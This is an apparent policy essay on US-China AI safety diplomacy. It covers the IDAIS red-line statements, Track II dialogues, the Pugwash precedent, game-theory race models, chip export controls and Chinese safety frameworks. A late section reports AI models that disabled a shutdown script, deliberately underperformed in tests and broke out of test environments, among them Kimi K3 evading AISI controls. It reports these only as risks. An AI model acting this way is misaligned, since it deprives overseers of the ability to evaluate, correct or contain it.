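| London, April 2026 | No list | Legally required tests and delayed release for models with dangerous cyber skills |

The Ditchley text, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces, would have governments switch off a system that crossed a red line, along with every copy. It left open what the lines were. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, supplied a first list:

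- **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
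- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Most of these lines concern a system's abilities, but the one on power seeking concerns its behaviour. A laboratory can test for an ability before release, but a ban on that ability would also cover a model that has strong safeguards and has never misbehaved. Developers can more easily accept a ban on behaviour, but a regulator may not discover a breach until after it has caused damage.

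IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, described how a government would know that a red line was near, but added no new red lines. Developers would watch for early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Above those thresholds, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system's design is safe. The statement also called for governments to cooperate on safety research separately from their competition over capabilities.

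In Shanghai the scientists turned to deception by AI systems. They said that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones. The new red lines would cover actions that AI must never take, and an international body would coordinate standards and verification.

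The London statement is mainly about people misusing AI. The scientists warned that within a year, terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities of a state, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears in a single clause near the end. The text, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in both languages, says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

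This emphasis is closer to what governments were prepared to discuss. A month later, Bessent gave almost the same reason for talking to China. But the change also exposes a weakness in the Beijing list. The London statement says that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which comes close to the list's cyber line and may cross it. The scientists did not address whether AI had crossed that line, and no institution was responsible for deciding.

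The English and Chinese versions do not always match. In the Ditchley statement, the English text says AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese text says it will. The London statement puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These look like translation slips, but a difference over the meaning of "non-state actors" could matter more. In the English version, the term includes any non-governmental body with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In the Chinese version, it means actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks under contract to a ministry would fit the first definition but not the second, and Western governments have often accused China of using such companies.

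Some signs suggest that the IDAIS ideas spread. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement two months before Zhipu became the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit itself. The Seoul ministers' two examples of severe risk also resemble the Beijing statement's red lines on weapons, deception and replication. But these ideas were already common among AI safety researchers, and Zhipu is not known to have met its Seoul deadline.

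The Shanghai AI Lab is a better case of possible influence. One of its researchers, Lu Chaochao, signed the Venice statement, and the lab's risk framework of July 2025 combines red lines with early-warning indicators, much as the statement proposed. But the lab may instead have influenced the statement. Its director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024, two months before Venice.

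Evidence about China's leaders is harder to interpret. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted by Stanford University. The scientists had been warning Chinese officials about this risk for more than two years. But the forum cautions that it is unclear whether the leaders share the safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals or are more broadly concerned with preserving human judgement and power.

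### Brookings, Tsinghua and the Lima statement

The dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings is more likely to have helped prepare an official agreement. It began five years before Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and much of its work was on defining terms. Governments that want to promise "human control" need to know whether they mean the same thing by it, as the confusion after the Shenzhen meeting showed.

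The dialogue came before the Lima agreement, but this does not show that it affected the wording. Good evidence would be a paper from the dialogue that contained the principle before November 2024, and a negotiator who said he had used it. Two participants discuss the talks in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Xiao says they have reduced misunderstanding, and Sun calls them a supplementary channel that can build consensus to support official talks. Neither credits the unofficial talks with the Lima agreement, though both had good reason to mention any such influence, and Sun attributes the agreement to the two presidents.

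The principle could have reached Lima without the dialogue. The United States had adopted a policy in 2022 of keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the REAIM Blueprint already contained similar language, so American negotiators did not need to get the idea from a think tank. The dialogue may have helped Chinese experts explain to their own officials why the sentence was harmless. That would be a real contribution, but such help rarely leaves a public record.

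### Businesspeople and the digital economy

The National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-US Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Trump and Xi met in South Korea while the dialogue was under way. The participants were former officials, academics and people from industry, and they addressed their recommendations to both governments.

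In their text, the participants asked for more on AI than either government had offered. They proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also called for official talks on comparable methods of testing models, and for leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control over AI, protected from other disputes between the two countries. They wanted both governments to promote AI red lines at the United Nations and to invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

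According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations text, participants also said the two countries used "safety" differently. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The participants thought comparable testing methods, but not uniform standards, were a realistic goal for the near future.

Much of the rest concerns trade. The participants recommended looser controls on chips for uses that do not affect national security, and joint projects in the United States with Chinese battery and robotics companies. One of the Chinese delegates was the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association. Including industry helps because companies know which controls are easy to evade, but it also means the recommendations are not the view of disinterested experts.

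Official talks have since moved partway towards this text's proposals. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, and Bessent put testing on his list of topics in November. The September announcements did not include a promise to leave each other's data centres alone. The text's advice to put more technical experts on government delegations seems to have had little effect on who leads the talks.

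Britain has a smaller dialogue with China on cybersecurity. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, and Peking University first brought British and Chinese experts together in March 2025, and again in January 2026. The second meeting covered ransomware and cross-border cybercrime, according to Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026). Cybercriminals target both countries, so this is a sensible place to start. The listed topics do not include state hacking, the subject of the public quarrel that November.

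### The Pugwash precedent

The Beijing statement says that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The best-known scientific part of that effort was the Pugwash Conferences. They grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and began two years later when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the meeting.

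In the early 1960s, talks on banning nuclear tests stalled over inspection. Instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet government saw foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic recording stations, later called "black boxes". That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept three such stations, but the United States still wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than he would allow. The 1963 treaty therefore left underground testing legal and did not use the black boxes. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary.

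Pugwash's influence on missile defence was slower and possibly greater. At a meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Many Soviet scientists found it strange to object to a defensive weapon. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reacted the same way when he met President Johnson in 1967. The scientists continued the argument at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

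Historians dispute how much credit the scientists deserve. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who drew on Soviet sources, argues that the contacts helped Soviet scientists change their government's mind. Sceptics emphasise the cost and poor performance of Soviet missile defences, and Moscow's wish to stop an American programme. These explanations are compatible, since a government with a material reason to negotiate may still need someone to make the case for doing so. Many of the Soviet delegates were close to the Kremlin, which led Western critics at the time to dismiss them as mouthpieces but also meant that their opinions could matter in Moscow. CAICT's researchers today are close to the Chinese government, and their opinions could matter in Beijing for the same reason.

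The comparison between Pugwash and talks on AI has limits. Many Pugwash scientists had worked on nuclear weapons or advised governments about them, whereas much of the equivalent knowledge of frontier AI belongs to companies. Talks that exclude company staff may be badly informed, but including them means dealing with commercial secrets as well as official ones. British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, on AI and nuclear weapons, calls for longer decision times and an end to cyber operations against nuclear command systems.

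### Statements that bind nobody

IDAIS signatories cannot force a government to register AI models or force a company to shut one down. At Ditchley and again in Beijing, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The Venice text proposed funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, and the London text gave no figure. There is little sign that the leading companies came close to spending a third.

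The agreement may also reflect who attends these talks. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on the red lines, Silicon UK reported. But people who accept an invitation to discuss AI catastrophe are likely to be worried about it already. Their consensus is weak evidence of what serving officials in Beijing or Washington think, so an outsider could easily overestimate how much the two governments agree.

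Defenders reply that the meetings are meant to prepare agreements, which only governments can make. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said AI was not ready for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Unofficial experts can work on both problems. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without any binding limits, as China Daily reported. A laboratory that learns a better way to test whether a model behaves differently when it is being evaluated can use that method even if its government has signed nothing.

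The reply is a convincing defence of holding the talks, which cost little, but it depends on somebody in power using the results. Participants in the digital economy dialogue recognised this and asked for a formal link to official talks in 2026. Bessent and He have particular reason to provide one because neither of their departments has much AI expertise.

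## How rivalry limits what talks can achieve

Officials with the power to act on a safety proposal may still reject it if they expect the other country to exploit their caution. Talks might change that expectation, but this helps only if each government would choose to be careful when it expects its rival to be careful too.

### An example with two states

The numbers in this example are made up. Two states are each about to deploy a powerful AI system, and each can test it carefully or rush. The table shows one state's payoffs, where higher is better. The other state faces the same choice.

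| | The other state tests | The other state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This state tests | 4 | 0 |
| This state rushes | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both test their AI systems before deploying them. But a state that tests alone gets nothing, because its rival deploys first and may cause an accident anyway.

If the other state will test with probability *p*, testing has an average payoff of 4*p* and rushing has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3. A state that puts the probability at 60% will rush, since it expects 2.6 from rushing and 2.4 from testing. If talks raise its estimate to 70%, testing becomes slightly better, with 2.8 against 2.7 for rushing. In this case, reassurance can change what a government does even without a binding agreement.

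Now suppose a state that rushes alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because being first brings a lasting military advantage. The average payoff from rushing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from testing, whatever the probability *p* that the rival will test. Even a state certain that its rival will test does better by rushing, so no reassurance can persuade it to be careful. The payoffs would have to change, for example through verification that exposes a rushing state before it gains much.

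Game theorists call the first version a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The Nobel laureate Robert Aumann noticed a problem with reassurance even in the trust dilemma. A state that has already decided to rush gets 3 if its rival tests and only 2 if its rival rushes, so it has the same reason as an honest state to promise to test. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

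*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a related model. Messages reveal nothing if sending them has no downside and every kind of sender, trustworthy or not, wants the other side to cooperate. They become partly informative once sending them is slightly worse for some kinds of sender than for others.

People seem to benefit more from talking than the theory predicts. In the laboratory games described in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, communication moved players towards the better outcome, but their agreements were fragile when the payoffs had the feature Aumann identified. Unlike laboratory volunteers, governments meet repeatedly and have reputations to protect, but they also have far more to gain from a successful lie.

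A promise is more convincing if a state that didn't mean it would lose a lot by making it. A government that planned to rush AI development would lose a lot by admitting foreign inspectors, but almost nothing by endorsing human control of AI at a summit.

### What the models of AI races assume

Researchers who model AI races disagree mainly about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

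*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Alignment work, which aims to make systems do what people intend, slows capability growth, so each country does as little of it as possible. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for the damage an AI disaster would do to the country itself.

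Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it believed the other would. They reason that states would race only if they thought superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a rival might attack to stop them from finishing it.

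A state's decision to build superintelligence can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to build one. In one hypothetical example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If reassurance reduced the 20% to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice.

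*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that cooperation is "robustly promising". But the payoffs in its decision table are judgements rather than measurements, and part of the argument holds only if the rivals can agree on some verification and enforcement.

In other models, the game changes with circumstances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they are more afraid of the advantage their rival would gain by winning, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In some intermediate cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake.

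The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper accepts that there is currently limited room for a moratorium. Its result about near-equals is also discouraging for diplomats, since most estimates put China only months behind the United States.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the leading system moves further ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race, among strategies that depend only on where the two companies stand. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, but it is stable for the leader to wait for safety knowledge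 to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do, so talks would be most useful there. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that fears military defeat has different motives from a company that maximises profit.

The models also support conflicting conclusions about how much rivals should know about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team can move faster by neglecting safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. The model includes a measure of enmity, which is highest when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When two teams have maximum enmity and dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill, the formulas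 give a 50% risk of disaster if neither team knows how capable either one is, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. With half the enmity, the risks fall to zero and 42%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge is dangerous because two teams that discover they are close in the race cut more corners. Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because one company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching and reacting. Governments also watch and react, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation.

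Simplifications like these limit what any of the models can show about diplomacy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so it cannot account for talks that help them learn faster.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

American export controls are the main reason Beijing suspects that safety talks are part of the AI race. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and Washington extended the controls to cover them in 2023.

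In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It then loosened some of the older controls, and in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a share of the revenue.

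The older controls covered shipments of chips, but Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power this way and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

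The rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed if a data centre later starts using them for such customers.

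The rule is only a partial ban. The Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models. A foreign state or criminal group would need those weights to run a dangerous model, so the repeal suggests that US officials cared more about keeping computing power from China than about stopping the models themselves from spreading.

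The Commerce Department said its rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, but Beijing saw it as a new restriction. The Business Times describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". US officials also complained that Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected.

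This history affects how Chinese officials interpret safety proposals. Washington cites national security both to justify the controls and to explain why it wants to discuss dangerous models. The Treasury helped write the new rule while its secretary was leading the AI talks. An agreement by both countries to stop training larger models could also preserve an American lead that the controls had helped create. Before the talks resumed, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian technology, according to AI Safety in China.

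The suspicion is reasonable when a proposal would limit computing power, but much less reasonable for an incident channel, which would not change China's access to chips.

### Charges of copying and spying

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. A developer can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without hacking into any systems, although American companies generally forbid distillation in their terms of use.

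OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. By May 2026, the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The dispute intensified again after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao Qian, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), describes the exchange as part of a cycle of escalation that could undermine the dialogue.

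Outsiders usually cannot verify an accusation of distillation. Two models may give similar answers because both were trained on web pages containing chatbot text, and the company making the accusation holds the best evidence, the record of who sent which questions. The accusation still affects the talks, because a developer that fears copying will be reluctant to discuss how its models work. But cancelling the talks would do little to stop distillation, since anyone who can use a model can try to distill it.

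In March 2024, American prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A less clear case came to light shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a former executive of a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. US officials suspect the former executive of being a Chinese spy, but this is an allegation. Huang had been the most prominent American opponent of chip controls, and The Business Times reports that Beijing had expected tougher controls since his resignation.

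Neither affair involved a safety dialogue. Both suggest that employees and business contacts are a more obvious route to secrets than a formal meeting where officials choose what to disclose. Katzke and Futerman see espionage as a reason a secret American project to build superintelligence might fail. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the project gives the United States no lead, and if they cannot, China may feel threatened enough to attack it.

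### China's own restrictions

China also uses its control over technology and materials against the United States. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons, then suspended the ban after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in 2025. Beijing could restore the ban by letting the suspension expire as scheduled on 27 November 2026. Chinese authorities also stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent.

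China describes some of its measures in terms of safety. According to Xiao, a Chinese government database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A security warning like this may be sincere, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese models. Americans cannot easily tell whether such a warning reflects a real concern or a commercial one, and Beijing has the same difficulty with chip controls.

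Rivalry also affects scientists. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and she wants them to be able to discuss safety without worrying that doing so will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. If governments discourage such contact, they lose the help of some of the people best able to judge whether the other side's safety claims are true.

### Whether to keep chips off the agenda

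Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested in May 2026 that discussing chips in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for the AI talks. Xiao later asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

The Chinese delegation raised the dispute over chips at the Geneva talks in 2024, and no second round followed. But the dispute did not prevent the Lima statement on nuclear weapons six months later, and the American election would have interrupted the talks anyway. The lack of a second round is therefore weak evidence that complaints about chips ruin talks.

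Neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen in November 2026 nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, Head Topics reports. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to China's account, even though the new chip rule was the kind of step Xiao had asked Washington to avoid.

Separating the subjects seems to have worked here, but Beijing may simply have needed Trump's goodwill. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, who thinks China's priority was to stop further controls and that divisions in the US government gave it a reason to stay close to the president. Trump also raised Beijing's hopes that week by suggesting that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

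The Cold War is a more encouraging precedent. From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods, including computers, to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They kept these restrictions in place while Washington and Moscow negotiated the missile agreements of 1972, and neither side had to settle the dispute over computers first.

AI negotiators can design an incident channel or agree on definitions without discussing chips. Keeping chips off the agenda makes such modest agreements easier, but it rules out the most ambitious ones, such as a limit on training, because the number of chips a country has largely determines what it can train.

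### The arguments against talking

One objection to talks is that they cause delay. Bill Drexel suggested in 2023 that Beijing might be using the safety discussion to gain time for its own developers. That is a good argument against a one-sided pause. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Ordinary talks give China much less of an advantage, because American companies keep building AI while diplomats meet.

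Critics also say that Washington holds back its own measures to protect the talks. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, made this complaint about the Biden administration in 2023. There is some evidence for it under Trump as well. American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, and he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The new rule came out the same day, so the summit did not stop every measure, but critics are right that officials have more reasons to delay when summits are frequent.

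Critics also fear that China will use the talks to gather intelligence. British ministers seem to have shared this concern in 2023, when China was left out of the session on testing advanced models. The concern applies mainly to technical meetings, where a question about how a test works may reveal what a model can do.

The objection about false reassurance is closest to Aumann's point. In the example with two states, a government that believes a dishonest rival and therefore tests gets nothing. Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that diplomatic initiatives with Beijing aim for cooperation but produce only complacency. They were writing about relations with China in general, and there is little sign so far that talks on AI have made Washington complacent. It tightened its controls in the same week that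 the presidents met. The danger of false reassurance would grow if the two governments signed a limit that neither could check.

### What supporters say in reply

Some of the strongest support for dialogue comes from people who are suspicious of China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She considers dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it shows American officials where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

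This is a good answer to the charge that only China gains information. But it also supports the critics, since a Chinese official could give the same reasons for attending. If both governments attend mainly to look for each other's weaknesses, each will disclose as little as it can, and they will probably learn less about safety than Chu hopes.

Xiao's case rests on the risk that a government will mistake a malfunction for an attack. It does not require the two sides to trust each other, and it holds even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state determined to race still has no interest in starting a war by accident.

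Better knowledge of a rival can also calm exaggerated fears without ending the desire to stay ahead. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American analysts had concluded from satellite photographs and other intelligence, rather than from talks, that it had only 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States. The estimate removed the mistaken fear of falling behind, but President Kennedy still went on to build hundreds more missiles.

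## Different values and different meanings of safety

Even governments that trusted each other could make poor agreements if they meant different things by safety. Two Chinese documents show most clearly what Beijing means by it. The generative AI measures of August 2023 legally bind companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from the standards committee TC260, which has published a new version every September since 2024.

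### Four dangers in the texts

| Danger | China's 2023 measures | China's framework, 2024–2026 | British and international texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons | No mention | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | Seoul ministers' statement: chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of control | No mention | Covered since 2024, more prominently in 2026 | Bletchley Declaration: failures of human control |
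| Harmful content | Bans obscenity and terrorism, but also much political speech | False or discriminatory content, and threats to "ideological security" | UK Online Safety Act: illegal material and material harmful to children |
| Political stability | Bans content that incites subversion or undermines national unity | "Cognitive warfare" and challenges to the social order | Disinformation and foreign interference |

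The two sides are closest on weapons. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use weapons of mass destruction. The ministers in Seoul had described nearly the same danger four months earlier. TC260 also told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's second version as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

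Neither side had settled how much help with a weapon an AI system could give before the risk became unacceptable. The Seoul ministers postponed setting the thresholds. The second Chinese framework introduced five risk levels, but it grades systems by their intelligence, use and scale, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A small model that is very good at designing pathogens could be hard to classify under those criteria.

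China's treatment of loss of control has changed more. In 2024, TC260 listed it last among AI risks, under ethics, just after AI's effects on traditional views of employment, fertility and education. It described a future system that might copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also treats the problem as a flaw in existing models, which may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire permissions without authorisation. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed in tests, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

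British testers have seen similar behaviour. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of an AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Chinese and British rules on content differ sharply. China's 2023 measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that damages the country's image. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against material such as child abuse images, but it does not stop a chatbot from criticising the prime minister. Both countries still want to keep AI from helping fraudsters and terrorists.

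They also share a fear of foreign manipulation. TC260's warning about cognitive warfare covers fake news and automated accounts used to interfere in other countries' affairs. The Bletchley signatories mentioned disinformation, and Britain made foreign interference a crime in 2023. But Chinese rules also treat criticism by China's own citizens as a threat, which no British government could accept as a matter of AI safety.

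Since 2024, TC260's framework has listed export restrictions by "certain countries" as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. The Bletchley Declaration does not include this risk. Chinese negotiators who raise chip controls in safety talks can therefore point to their own definition of safety, even if they are also looking for leverage.

### Anquan

In English, AI researchers often use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate attacks, while the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The Chinese title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard for generative AI, contains *anquan* twice. The English translation uses "security" for one and "safety" for the other. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the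 most natural Chinese translation of the name stayed the same.

The official Chinese concept is also broader than the English "safety" or "security". AI Safety in China reports that a government white paper in May 2025 listed AI among more than 20 fields of "big security". Under Xi's national security doctrine, the most basic of these fields is political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power. According to Concordia AI, an essay from a research centre close to the security authorities even counted developing AI more slowly than other countries as a risk.

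Different meanings of safety make joint texts easier to sign but harder to apply. Suppose the American and Chinese governments promised to tell each other about "serious AI safety incidents". An American official would expect to hear about a model that had escaped from a laboratory. A Chinese official might also report a foreign chatbot spreading calls for protest, and expect help in stopping it. Each side could then believe it had kept the agreement and accuse the other of breaking it.

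Negotiators can avoid much of this by describing the event they fear. The Lima statement refers specifically to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not depend on anyone's definition of safety. Translation is probably the smaller problem. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised" (Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*).

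### What Chinese rules make companies do

Those priorities are easiest to see in what the government enforces. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The passages on weapons and loss of control appear in a voluntary framework.

The generative AI standard, which took effect in November 2025, shows the difference. It lists 31 risks for companies to test for, in five categories, one of which is violation of core socialist values. An early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the drafters removed that passage from the draft standard and did not restore it. AI Safety in China says the standard is voluntary in name only, because companies must submit keyword lists and test data when they register. However, Georgetown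 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, was unsure how far officials could enforce the stricter parts while companies were updating their models so quickly.

A Chinese company therefore had a much stronger official incentive to check whether its chatbot would insult the party than whether it would help make a pathogen. This is good evidence for sceptics, but China differs less from Britain here than it might seem, because Britain's AISI also relies on developers' cooperation to test their models.

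China's rules may be catching up with its framework. In May 2026, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Outlook India reports that officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may already use the third framework as a benchmark. If the agent standard requires tests for deception or escape, a Chinese negotiator will be able to cite duties that bind companies.

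### How careful Chinese developers are

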